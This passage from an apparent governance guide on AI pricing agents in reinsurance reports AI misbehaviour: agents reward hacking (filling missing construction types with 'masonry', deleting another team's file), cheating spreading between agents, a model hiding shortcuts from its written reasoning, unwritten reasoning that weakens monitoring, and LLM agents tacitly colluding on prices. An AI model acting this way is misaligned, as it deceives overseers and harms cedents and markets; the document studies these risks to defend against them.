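| Data | Anyone who can add files | Last year's wordings added to the search library | The agent applies an exclusion that no longer exists |

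The company should treat one combination of these parts as the model, give it a release number and allow only approved releases to run. Five parts with three versions each make 243 combinations, more than anyone will test, and a combination that passed may fail when a new catastrophe model replaces the old one.

SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. A catastrophe model fits that definition, but the rating formula does not because it is simple arithmetic. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI, so the guidance does not cover the AI agent, even though errors such as the missed flood endorsement come entirely from it.

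### Where the guidance stands

SR 26-2 replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, in April 2026. It is most relevant to banks with more than $30bn of assets, and the regulators do not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They left out generative and agentic AI because it is "novel and rapidly evolving", but they still expect banks to determine suitable controls through their own risk management. The OCC, which regulates national banks, announced a request for information on the subject in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026).

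The same regulator has since given examiners a framework for "Super Intelligence", a term that includes agents. The framework covers testing, monitoring, suppliers and extending model risk management, and it provides a method for sorting agents into risk tiers (OCC, 2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of American banks, has also published questions and risk tiers for examining AI. None of this binds a reinsurer, but it is a useful source of questions.

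The British counterpart is the PRA's *SS1/23* (2023). Its five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce the remaining risk. They apply to a bank's own models and those from suppliers, including AI models. A footnote excludes insurers and reinsurers, whose internal capital models have their own validation rules.

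The PRA's model risk principles for banks had no equivalent for insurers in the first quarter of 2026, according to Burning Cost (2026), a blog that promotes its own pricing software. In April, the PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026) extended the principles to banks' stress-test models but not to insurers. On 5 August, the PRA's rulebook page for *SS1/23*, the statement that sets out the principles, still listed it as applying only to banks and similar firms. Two deputy governors of the Bank of England, Breeden and Woods (2026), told ministers in April that they intended to build on the principles during the year, so a UK reinsurer should check for a newer text.

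British actuaries already have professional duties covering AI models. Burning Cost reports that the Financial Reporting Council's technical actuarial standards have explicitly covered bias, governance and stability in these models since October 2024, and that Lloyd's requires syndicates to document their models' limitations.

### Testing the whole system

In late 2025 the Bank of England held three roundtables on AI, one of them with insurers. Several participants said that traditional validation, which tries to understand how a model turns inputs into outputs, would not be sustainable as generative AI and agents spread. They thought it unworkable for the most complex systems and wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails around the results of the whole system.

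These were regulated firms describing rules they have to follow, and easier validation would save them money. Most also saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. But they are right on the main point, because nobody can trace a language model's reading of a flood clause step by step, as a validator can trace the rating formula.

Their alternative also has weaknesses, which are worse in reinsurance than in most of finance. Tests cover only the situations someone thought to include. Monitoring relies on quick results, which catastrophe layers do not provide. Guardrails let a price of $3.33m through because it is within every limit. A test of the whole system may show that a price is wrong but not which part caused the error.

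A reinsurer can avoid some of this by validating each part as strictly as that part allows. Actuaries can still examine the formula, the catastrophe model and any code the agent uses piece by piece. Whole-system tests are then needed only for how the agent reads documents and chooses its steps.

### Retesting after a supplier's update

Supplier updates are the hardest changes to control because the reinsurer chooses neither their timing nor their content. The contract should let the reinsurer stay on a fixed version, require notice before the supplier withdraws it, and keep the old and new versions available together for a period so that the reinsurer can retest.

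1. Take a fixed set of 200 past treaties with agreed reference answers, including the paired wordings and incomplete submissions from the original tests. Add 50 recent treaties that the agent's developers have never seen.
2. Write down the tolerances before running anything.
3. Run the old and new versions side by side, five times each, with the same instructions, tools and data. The differences between the old version's own runs show how much variation is normal.
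4. Have experts read every treaty on which the two versions disagree.
5. Let the new version work on live submissions for two weeks without sending anything, while the old one continues to prepare the quotes.
6. Move a tenth of the treaties to the new version, then the rest, and keep the old one ready.

The unseen treaties matter because developers tend to edit an agent's instructions until it passes the tests they know. Burning Cost quotes a PRA warning to banks that machine learning models are "particularly prone to overfitting", meaning they fit their training examples too closely and do worse on new ones. An agent's instructions can overfit the known tests in the same way.

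Comparing total scores can hide many changes in individual results. Suppose the old version misreads ten of the 200 treaties, and the new one corrects three of those but misreads 12 others, for a total of 19 errors. The versions differ on 15 treaties, and the new one is wrong on 12 of them. If the two were equally good, a split at least that bad for the new version would happen less than 2% of the time, so the company should reject the update or find out what the 12 treaties have in common. If the new version had instead corrected nine and misread nine others, the totals would match even though the results for 18 treaties had changed.

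Tolerances depend on the business. For the reinsurer with €400m of catastrophe premium, these would be reasonable:

| Measure | Tolerance |
|---|---|
| Total premium for the fixed set | Within 1% of the old version's, apart from corrected errors |
| New errors that move a premium by over 10% | Fewer than the errors corrected, with a rule that sends each such clause to a person |
| Treaties referred to a person | Within three percentage points of the old share, in either direction |
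| Missing information that the agent fails to report | No more cases than before |
| Successful attempts to exceed a limit | None |

The first tolerance guards against small biases that add up across the portfolio, where 1% is €4m a year.

Companies should also follow up when a new version performs better than the old one. If the new version finds a flood endorsement that the old one missed, the company has probably underpriced treaties that are still in force. Underwriters should look for the same clause in the current portfolio before the next renewal, and portfolio managers should correct the exposure figures at once.

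Some suppliers may change a model without notice. A company can check for this by running the same 20 treaties through the model every week. Twenty random treaties would usually expose a fault that affects 10% of treaties, but would have only an 18% chance of exposing one that affects 1%. The weekly set should therefore be made up of treaties with wordings that have caused problems before.

The company should rehearse returning to the previous version together with the stop procedure, which already covers open quotes. Restoring the old language model is not enough if the agent keeps notes or shares a workspace with other agents, because the new version's mistakes may remain in the notes or workspace.

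### Cheating on tasks

An agent can pass a check without doing the work the check is meant to confirm, which researchers call reward hacking. Suppose a pricing tool won't run until every address has a construction type, and the broker hasn't replied. An agent could enter "masonry" for all 4,000 addresses and produce a quote that looks complete.

Some models cheat far more often than others. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the model-testing company Gray Swan, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Among Google's models, it was 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash as 62.8%. A company that approves a supplier instead of a specific model could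 therefore switch from a model that cheats in 8% of runs to one that cheats in 63% without breaking its own policy.

Small differences in the average cheating rate mean less, because the average covers 25 scenarios and a model that always cheated in one of them and never in the others would score 4%. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. None of the reported examples involves a reinsurance treaty, so a reinsurer should build its own scenarios, such as one with missing construction types. Even if an agent behaved honestly in 50 runs, its true cheating rate could still be as high as about 6%.

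A program that searches the agent's logs for cheating will also miss some of it. For that reason, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which used a language model to review agents' steps in its evaluations, treats the cheating rates it found as lower bounds.

Cheating can spread from one agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. On a new problem with an empty shared record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record.

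In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A reinsurer that finds invented construction types in one submission should therefore delete them from every workspace that other agents can read, because agents could still copy an entry that was only marked "rejected". It should then check the recent files of the agents that could read those workspaces.

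### Errors that many treaties share

Suppose an agent reads 40 treaties and has a 5% chance of misreading each. The expected number of misread treaties is two. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is 1.4. If the agent reads all 40 correctly or misreads all 40, because they contain the same clause, the expected number is still two but the standard deviation is 8.7. The general formula for n treaties, each with error probability p, is

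variance = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between any two errors. A correlation of only 0.1 raises the standard deviation from 1.4 to 3.1. Real portfolios probably fall somewhere between the extremes, because treaties from one broker tend to share wording. With four standard wordings, ten treaties on each, and every wording either right or wrong throughout, the standard deviation is 4.4.

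If each misreading costs $1.11m of premium, as in the flood example, the expected shortfall is $2.2m in both cases. With independent errors, the company would misread ten or more treaties about once in 50,000 renewals. With a single shared error, it would underprice all 40 treaties once in 20 renewals, by $44m in total. An average error rate doesn't show this difference, so a validation report should also state which errors tend to occur together.

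Shared errors are at least easier to find than independent ones. If the agent misreads the same clause in all 40 treaties, an expert who carefully rereads any one of them will find the error, whereas finding independent errors requires rereading all 40. Before each renewal season, a reinsurer should therefore group its treaties by wording and have an expert read at least one from every group.

The Federal Reserve asks banks to assess the aggregate risk that arises when several models rely on the same assumptions, data or methods. A reinsurer can use its inventory to assess the same risk. If the pricing, exposure and claims agents all run on one supplier's model, a search for that model should return all three.

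### Dependence on a few suppliers

The supplier can also fail altogether. A company might have 200 treaties left to price in the last ten working days of December. If the agent saves two person-days on each, losing it adds 400 person-days of work, enough to require 40 extra people. Few companies have 40 spare underwriters at that time of year, so the fallback has to include a list of treaties to decline or to renew on simpler terms.

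A second supplier helps only if the company has already tested its model in the same agent, with the same instructions and tools. Sending a few treaties a month through the second model costs little and shows whether the switch would work. Some participants in the Bank of England roundtables expected switching to become harder as agents spread through firms' core processes. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) set out examples of good and poor practice in October 2026, and O'Hanlon's *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (2026) reported on that risk.

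Dependence has a different effect on the market as a whole. Suppose five reinsurers quote for the example layer, each has a 5% chance of missing the flood endorsement, and any quote that misses it is cheaper than those that don't.

| The five reinsurers use | Chance that the cheapest quote contains the mistake | Chance that all five do |
|---|---|---|
| Five models with independent errors | 22.6% | About 1 in 3.2 million |
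| Two models, with independent errors | 9.8% | 0.25% |
| One model | 5% | 5% |

When the five companies use separate models, a bad quote wins more often, but only one company has made the mistake, and the gap between its price and its rivals' may alert it. When they share one model, all five quote about $3.33m, and because they agree, the figure looks like a market price. A retrocessionaire using the same model would also miss the endorsement. The companies then discover the mistake only after a flood, when all five have too little capital to cover it.

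Shared catastrophe models carry a similar risk, but vendors document them and announce new releases, and each reinsurer adjusts the results to its own view of risk. By contrast, nobody publishes a list of the clauses that a language model misreads.

The Bank of England treats shared models as a financial stability issue. Breeden and Woods report that its AI Consortium, a group of public and private experts, is studying concentration among model suppliers and how AI could speed up contagion in financial markets. The group was due to report in 2026. It focuses mainly on credit and trading, where firms react to each other within seconds. Reinsurance treaties renew once a year, which slows contagion but also means a shared mistake can remain in the market for 12 months.

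### Agents that learn not to compete

Agents could also make reinsurance too expensive by learning to avoid undercutting each other. Economists call this tacit collusion, because prices stay high without any agreement or message between the companies.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, by Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020), reports the best-known experiment, in which simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, although neither had instructions to cooperate. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own price in response, and then both gradually returned to the high price.

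Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied German petrol stations and found that where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted pricing software. They had to infer adoption from changes in each station's pricing, so the result is less certain than the laboratory one.

A rough calculation shows why high prices could hold in reinsurance. Suppose five reinsurers share the example layer equally at $5.44m, which is $1m above the technical premium. After expenses, the extra profit is $0.9m a year, or $0.18m each. A reinsurer that undercuts the others slightly and takes the whole layer gains $0.72m in the first year. If its rivals then return to $4.44m for good, it loses $0.18m in every later year, worth $1.8m today at a 10% discount rate. Undercutting is therefore unprofitable, and on these assumptions it becomes profitable only when more than 11 reinsurers share the layer.

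Several features of the market make this harder than the calculation suggests. Reinsurers seldom see all their rivals' quotes, brokers try to make them compete against each other, and new capital tends to enter the market when prices are high. The programs in the 2020 experiment also needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, while a treaty that renews annually has only one round a year.

Language models weaken that last objection because they already have general knowledge about pricing. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that pricing agents built on them quickly reached high prices in a simulated market, and that small differences in the wording of their instructions changed how high those prices were. An instruction such as "avoid starting a price war" may look like ordinary commercial advice but could change the prices the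 agents reach.

When a company changes a pricing agent's instructions, it needs to test how the agent competes as well as how accurately it prices. The company can run several copies of the agent through 20 simulated renewals, with and without access to each other's past quotes, and compare their prices with the technical premium. It can then force one copy to undercut the others and check whether they cut their prices in response and later raise them again. If prices are higher only when the copies see each other's quotes, the company should stop showing the agent rivals' prices and leave the commercial adjustment to an underwriter.

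## Keeping records from which a decision can be reconstructed

Once an agent works on live treaties, people will ask about particular quotes, sometimes years later. Good results from validators' tests on past treaties won't be enough to answer them. An internal auditor who samples the example treaty will want to know whether staff followed the approved process. A supervisor who finds an error in a capital figure will ask which quotes relied on it. An arbitrator may have to decide in 2031 whether the reinsurer knew in December 2026 that the contract covered flood.

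Anyone reviewing an agent's decision needs to establish what information the agent had, what it did, which version ran and under what limits, and who approved the result. The company can answer these questions from a decision record, which stores the inputs, versions, steps, outputs and approvals behind one decision.

### A record for the example treaty

Suppose the agent prices the layer of $50m above $50m on 11 December 2026 and finds the flood endorsement. Its record might look like this (the names and codes are invented for this example).

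| Question | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent have? | Documents and their hashes | Contract wording, 34 pages, 9c41…e07b; property list, 52,000 addresses, 27fa…b310; loss history, d85e…41c6 |
| | Missing information | Construction type for 4,000 addresses; question to broker released 09:20, no reply before the quote |
| Which version ran? | Agent | Release 14, with its language model, settings, instructions, tools and data |
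| | Catastrophe model | Version 12.1, company's loss adjustments of October 2026, 10,000 simulated years, random seed 8841 |
| Under which limits? | Authority at that moment | Quote subject to approval; $780m of the $900m regional limit in use |
| What did it do? | Tool calls | 23 calls, each with its request, response, errors and time |
| | Terms found | Page 7 excludes flood; endorsement on page 19 restores cover for flood caused by a named storm |
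| | Result | 5% chance of total loss, $15m of capital, technical premium $4.44m |
| | Rejected alternatives | Wind only, $3.33m, because of the endorsement; all 4,000 houses masonry, $4.28m, refused by catastrophe analyst |
| Who approved it? | Assumptions | R. Osei, catastrophe analyst, approved a regional mix of construction types, 11:42 |
| | Override | M. Keller, underwriter, cut the quote to $4.30m, 14:26: "Keep long-standing client; expected return 9.1%" |
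| | Release | Keller, authority up to $50m; opened draft 14:02, opened page 19 at 14:09, released quote 14:31 |
| What left the company? | Final output | Quote and covering email, with hashes; valid until 18 December |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. If anyone changes a comma in the wording, the code changes, so the arbitrator can confirm that the archived file is the one the agent opened. The company must keep the file too, because nobody can recover a contract from its hash.

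Recording the rejected alternatives protects the company as well as the auditor. The catastrophe model's job log will contain a wind-only run that produced a lower price. Without a note of why the agent discarded it, someone might later suspect that the company kept running the model until it got the price it wanted. For a capital calculation, the number of portfolios the agent compared belongs in this field.

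Records can lose this kind of detail without anyone noticing. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, analysed 2,957 runs of AI models on two simulated financial tasks and found faults in the experiment's logs. For Anthropic's models, the logs recorded the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) as zero, but the software had never sent that setting. In some cases the software had also replaced the results of tool calls with empty lists. When it could not find a valid decision in a model's answer, it entered a default one, and the logs do not show which decisions are defaults. A reinsurer should therefore store exactly what its software sent and received, and use different entries for "no result" and "not recorded".

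The approval fields need the same care. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough, because many serious failures come from breakdowns in how people delegate, oversee and correct work. An ordinary log would show that Keller released the quote, but not that Keller changed the price or opened the page with the endorsement.

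### EIOPA's template and the AI Act's logs

Solvency II's detailed rules already require insurers to keep adequate and orderly records of their business. For AI systems, EIOPA interprets this to include the training and test data and the modelling methods, in proportion to the risk. The annex to its Opinion lists eleven kinds of record for higher-risk uses:

- why the company uses AI for the task
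- how the system fits into its IT
- which staff designed and built it, and their training needs
- how the company collected the data
- how it prepared the data
- how it keeps improving the data
- why it chose this type of algorithm, with exact references for the software libraries
- the code and, for high-impact uses only, the training data and random seeds
- how it measures performance, and what level is good enough
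- how it protects the system from attack
- the impact assessment, and the measures taken in response

EIOPA took the list from a 2021 report by its stakeholder group and calls it illustrative. The blog Burning Cost treats it as a nine-field template and several of its items as requirements, which makes the list sound more binding than it is. The blog's advice to start with library versions and random seeds is still useful, because companies often lack them and have trouble recovering them later.

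A reinsurer that rents its language model cannot record the training data, because the supplier does not share it. If full records would be too burdensome, EIOPA allows other measures that keep a system auditable. For an agent, the reinsurer could record the supplier's exact version identifier, its own instructions to the agent and the full results of its tests on past treaties.

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as an agent that assesses someone's application for life insurance, to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article also lists minimum fields, including the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results, but only for remote biometric identification, such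 as matching faces in a crowd. A life reinsurer therefore has to work out its own fields, although BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping* incorrectly presents the listed ones as requirements for every high-risk system.

| | EIOPA's annex | Article 12 | Decision record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Higher-risk uses outside the Act's high-risk category | High-risk systems | Any quote, capital figure or payment an agent helped to produce |
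| Status | Illustrative | Binding from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* | The company's own way of meeting its general duties |
| Describes | How the company built and tested the system | What happened while it ran | How one decision came about |

A property reinsurer could complete all eleven of EIOPA's records and still be unable to show who approved the $4.30m quote, so it also needs the decision record, even though no rule prescribes its fields.

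### Replay, reconstruction and explanation

People who ask for an "audit trail" may want replay, reconstruction or explanation. Replay means running the agent again on the same inputs to see whether it gives the same answer. Reconstruction means following the original run through its stored steps. Explanation means finding out why the agent chose one answer over another. A company can reconstruct a run completely and still be unable to replay or explain it.

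Replaying a decision often fails because a language model's answers vary between runs, even with the temperature set to zero. One cause is that computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the result. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A supplier's servers may add in a different order depending on how many other customers' requests they are handling. If "covered" and "excluded" are almost equally likely as the next word, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model writes, and with it the rest of the answer.

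By the time an auditor reruns the December quote in June, the vendor may also have updated the catastrophe model, and the broker may have corrected the property list. Khatchadourian distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again, from a controlled replay, in which it receives saved responses. A controlled replay keeps the data the same, but the agent may make a tool call it did not make before, and the archive will have no response for it.

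Differences also accumulate across steps. If each step has a 97% chance of repeating, a 30-step run repeats in full only 40% of the time.

An agent can reach the same decision by different steps each time it runs. In one of Khatchadourian's tasks, agents had to investigate errors in financial data. Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs on 84% of cases, but used the same tools in the same order on only 26%. In a case with a negative trade price, it chose to quarantine the record in all three runs but called the tool for alerting a person in only one. The reverse also happened on a task about suspicious transactions, where another model used the same sequence of tools on three cases but changed its decision between runs.

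These percentages depend on the number of runs. In Khatchadourian's example, a system returns one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Its answers will all match in 73% of cases after three runs, but in only 43% after eight. A supplier that advertises "98% repeatable" should say how many runs it used. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, also points out that high repeatability does not indicate accuracy.

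Storing every intermediate output avoids most of these problems. With the full record of the example treaty, an auditor can compare the agent's reading with page 19 of the wording. Rerunning the formula should give exactly $4.44m, and the catastrophe model should produce the same 500 years of total loss if the company can still run version 12.1 with the same seed. The language model doesn't have to produce the same outputs again, because the auditor can check each one in another way. On a small scale, Hatzesberger and Nonneman saved their model's raw answers so that others could reproduce the later calculations without rerunning the model.

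Replay can still show how the agent usually behaves. Suppose the auditor runs the stored documents through release 14 another 20 times and the agent misses the endorsement in three of those runs. The December quote then used the right terms partly by luck, and underwriters should reread other treaties that contain the same wording.

### How far to trust the agent's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a company should keep whatever part of it the supplier provides. But the agent may write a better-sounding reason than the one it acted on. For the example treaty, it might write that the catastrophe run must include flood because the endorsement restores flood cover, when it actually included flood because last year's pricing file did.

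Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend monitoring models' reasoning alongside other safety methods. They warn that this monitoring will miss some misbehaviour, and that the opportunity to do it may be fragile because it depends on how developers train their models.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe an example from Google, a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally affected a model's written reasoning. The model wrote about shortcuts less but did not take fewer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words related to shortcuts fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from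 11.2% to 36.4%. The run was small and Google did not use it for any product. But a reinsurer cannot see how its own supplier trained a model, so it should ask whether the supplier penalises or rewards what the model writes in its reasoning.

Newer models can also do more without writing anything down. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without any written working, according to the Chinese news report 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Models tested earlier could manage only about six minutes' worth at most. Interpreting a flood clause may well need less unwritten work than the problems GPT-6 Astra solved.

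An agent's recorded reasoning is better evidence of a fault than of good conduct. If the agent wrote "no reply from the broker, so I will enter masonry", an auditor has a strong lead to check against the property file. The auditor learns much less from reasoning that contains nothing suspicious.

### Changing one input at a time

Auditors can test a stated reason by extending the paired-treaty test to change only the input the reason refers to. For the example treaty, they would run release 14 on four versions of the same file.

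| Version of the file | Price if the agent relies on the endorsement | Price if it copies last year's file | Price if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $4.44m | $4.44m | $4.44m |
| Endorsement removed | $3.33m | $4.44m | $4.44m |
| Last year's file lists flood as excluded | $4.44m | $3.33m | $4.44m |
| Both changes | $3.33m | $3.33m | $3.33m |

The auditor cannot tell from the original file which of the three explanations is correct, however convincing the agent's reasoning is. The auditor also needs the version with both changes, as the last column shows. An agent that includes flood if it finds either source would give the same price after each single change, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that neither document mattered.

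Because answers vary between runs, the auditor should run each version about 20 times. If the agent includes flood in 19 runs on the original and in 2 runs without the endorsement, the endorsement clearly matters. If the counts are 19 and 15, chance would produce a drop at least that large about 9% of the time, so more runs are needed. Khatchadourian recommends deciding beforehand which results should change and which should stay the same. This stops the auditor from finding a reason for every outcome.

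The same method can reveal influences that are missing from the agent's stated reasoning. An auditor can replace the cedent's name, move the endorsement to another page or delete a sentence in which the broker says that competitors are quoting $3.5m. None of these changes should affect the technical premium.

If the supplier has withdrawn the old language model, a test on its successor shows little about the December quote. The company should therefore run these tests on the old model as soon as a large treaty leads to a dispute, and store the results.

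EIOPA expects companies to be able to give auditors and supervisors a comprehensive explanation of how an AI system works. A table of tested changes is a sounder basis for that explanation than accounts written by the agent itself or, as in ClauseLens, by a separate program.

### Making alterations visible

A company in a dispute over $50m has a motive to improve its records, so it needs a way to show that it hasn't. Hatzesberger and Nonneman recommend logs that nobody can alter, covering instructions, retrieved documents, the model's responses and human review decisions. One common technique links the records in a chain:

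hₙ = H(recordₙ, hₙ₋₁)

H is the hash function and hₙ is the code stored with record n. Each code depends on the one before it. If someone changes Keller's override three months later, the code for that record no longer matches, and neither does any code after it.

Someone with full control of the archive could recalculate the whole chain. The company can make this detectable by sending the latest code every evening to an outside party, such as its external auditor or a timestamping service. If someone rewrote the December records in March, the new codes would not match those the outside party already holds. The code reveals nothing about the treaties, so sending it does not breach confidentiality.

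A chain cannot reveal an unrecorded event or show that an entry was true when written. The software around the agent should write the records, and the agent should have no access to them. Staff should compare the archive with independent lists each week. If the quoting system sent 60 quotes and the archive holds 59 records, someone has to find the missing one. Corrections should go in as new entries, with the old ones left in place.

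### Keeping records for decades

The AI Act requires a company that uses a high-risk system to keep its logs for at least six months. That is far too short for reinsurance, as the forty-year-old contracts in the Equitas case show. Asbestos can cause cancer decades after a worker breathes it in, so a liability treaty signed in 2027 could produce its first dispute in the 2060s.

The retention period should therefore depend on the line of business. For a property treaty, the company might keep records until it has settled every claim and the legal time limit for disputes has passed, perhaps 10 to 15 years in all. For liability treaties, 50 years is a reasonable starting point.

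Storing the records is cheap. A reinsurer making 5,000 decisions a year, with a 200-megabyte record for each, would add one terabyte a year. At $20 per terabyte a month, storing forty years of records would cost $9,600 a year.

Keeping the records readable is harder. The language model will probably be unavailable within a few years, and the 2026 catastrophe model may not run on any computer in 2060. For most of a liability treaty's life, the company will therefore be unable to replay a decision and will have to reconstruct it from the records. It should save documents in widely used formats and keep the catastrophe model's losses for each simulated year as a plain table, so that a future actuary can recalculate the price without the original software. It should also recalculate the hash codes for the whole archive with a newer function before cryptographers break the current one.

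Data protection law limits how long a company may keep personal data. The record of a hurricane treaty needs locations and building types but not homeowners' names, which staff can remove before the agent sees the file. Life and liability records often have to include personal details, so the company can encrypt each cedent's files with a separate key and destroy the key when the retention period ends. If the chain uses hashes of the encrypted files, auditors can still verify it after the key is destroyed.

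### Cedents' data and legal privilege

An archive of decision records contains every cedent's losses, values and prices. A pricing agent should not have general access to it, even though the records would be useful for pricing. An agent that looked up similar treaties could use one insurer's confidential loss history when quoting for its competitor, or repeat a figure from it in an email. The agent's access should be limited to the current treaty and that treaty's past renewals, and the system should log everyone who opens a record.

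The company should also assume that a court may order it to show its records to an opponent, as in the UnitedHealth case. English law protects confidential communications with a lawyer for legal advice, and documents made mainly for litigation that the parties can reasonably expect. Records that the company makes for every quote in the ordinary course of business have neither protection, even if it copies in a lawyer.

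Staff should keep legal advice out of the decision record. Suppose a claims manager overrides the agent's proposal to refuse to pay $10m and writes "counsel thinks we would lose". The company may have to argue over whether that sentence is protected from disclosure, and other staff or agents with access to the file may already have spread it. The manager should record the decision and the facts behind it, and keep the advice in a separate workspace that no shared agent can search. The rules on protection differ between countries, particularly for in-house lawyers, so the legal department should decide how staff record legal advice before a dispute begins.

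Once a dispute is likely, the company must suspend routine deletion of anything relevant, including the agent's old releases and test results. If an automatic clean-up removes them, the company could appear to have destroyed evidence.

### Records held by suppliers

Parts of the record are first created on other companies' computers. The language model's supplier processes each request, the catastrophe model's vendor may run the simulation on its own servers, and a placing platform records when the broker accepted the quote.

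Suppliers have reason to delete this material quickly to protect confidentiality, but an arbitrator may need it decades later. The reinsurer can meet both needs by saving its own copy of every request and response as they pass through its systems, and requiring the supplier to delete its copy after a short period. Hatzesberger and Nonneman warn that suppliers' promises to delete data are hard to verify. For the most sensitive treaties, they suggest the alternative of running a model on the company's own computers or in a private cloud.

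Several suppliers give the reinsurer only a summary of a model's reasoning, and the record should label it as a summary. Contracts should state what the supplier keeps and for how long, whether it will confirm which model version ran on a given date, and whether it will give evidence in an arbitration. They should also let the reinsurer export its records if the supplier closes or the relationship ends.

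To find gaps in its records, the company should have someone outside the pricing team pick an old quote at random once a year and try to rebuild it from the company's own archive, with access to every supplier switched off.

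## Making human review effective

The decision record for the example treaty shows that the underwriter, Keller, opened the page with the flood endorsement and released the quote 22 minutes later, but not whether Keller would have noticed if the agent had missed the endorsement. A company that relies on people to catch an agent's mistakes therefore has to measure how many they catch.

Suppose an agent prepares 1,000 quotes and 30 of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 70% of the errors corrects 21 and misses nine. After a year of mostly correct quotes, the same reviewer trusts the agent more, reads less closely and catches only 40%, correcting 12 and missing 18. If each uncorrected error costs $1.11m of premium, as the missed endorsement does, and brokers accept all the quotes, the shortfall doubles from about $10m to about $20m.

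The company could easily mistake this decline for good news, because its reports would show corrections falling from 21 to 12, as they would if the agent had improved.

Reviewers can also make correct quotes wrong. If the careful reviewer wrongly changes 2% of the 970 correct quotes, that adds 19 errors, and 28 wrong quotes leave the company, compared with 30 without review.

### Experiments on people who check AI

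Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The closest evidence to underwriting comes from lending, where the opposite fault, ignoring good advice, also matters.

In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) asked 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors to approve or deny simplified versions of real loan applications, with a small bonus for each correct decision. Some had no AI, some saw an AI model's risk score as a probability, and some saw only whether the score was above a threshold. Showing the probability made decisions about two percentage points more accurate than no AI, while showing only whether it was above 50% made them six points more accurate. Specialists who saw the probability also took longer, and their decisions were about ten points less accurate than the best possible use of the score would have made them. The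 yes/no signal closed 40% of that gap.

Underwriters may still need to see more than "yes" or "no". The specialists in this experiment knew nothing useful that the model did not, but an underwriter may know, for example, that the cedent has just lost its head of claims. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (2025) suggests that people add value through such knowledge. It used loan records from a small-business lender and found that officers added more to profits, beyond the AI's recommendations, when decisions depended more on soft information. They added less when their own incentives or limited attention interfered.

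Encouraging reviewers to question the AI seems to improve their decisions. In a field experiment, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically rather than accept them automatically, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026).

Medical studies measure automation bias more directly, and their results vary widely. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the shares were 82.3% and 45.5%. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found automation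 bias in only about 7% of pathologists' cases. Those pathologists tended to stick to their first assessment when the AI disagreed, whether or not the AI was right.

The choice of participants may be part of the explanation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing something like their real job found much weaker evidence or none. Underwriters would be doing their real job, so the mammogram figures are probably too pessimistic for them. But an underwriter may see hundreds of correct quotes before the first wrong one, and the radiologists showed automation bias after only ten correct results.

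The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct the AI's errors when doing so took extra effort. A reinsurer creates the same problem if its underwriters can accept a price with one click but must fill in a form to change it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, though there were few cases, and it may have made the resulting errors worse. This is a concern in the last week of December, when underwriters are working to finish the January 1 renewals.

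### Choosing a form of oversight

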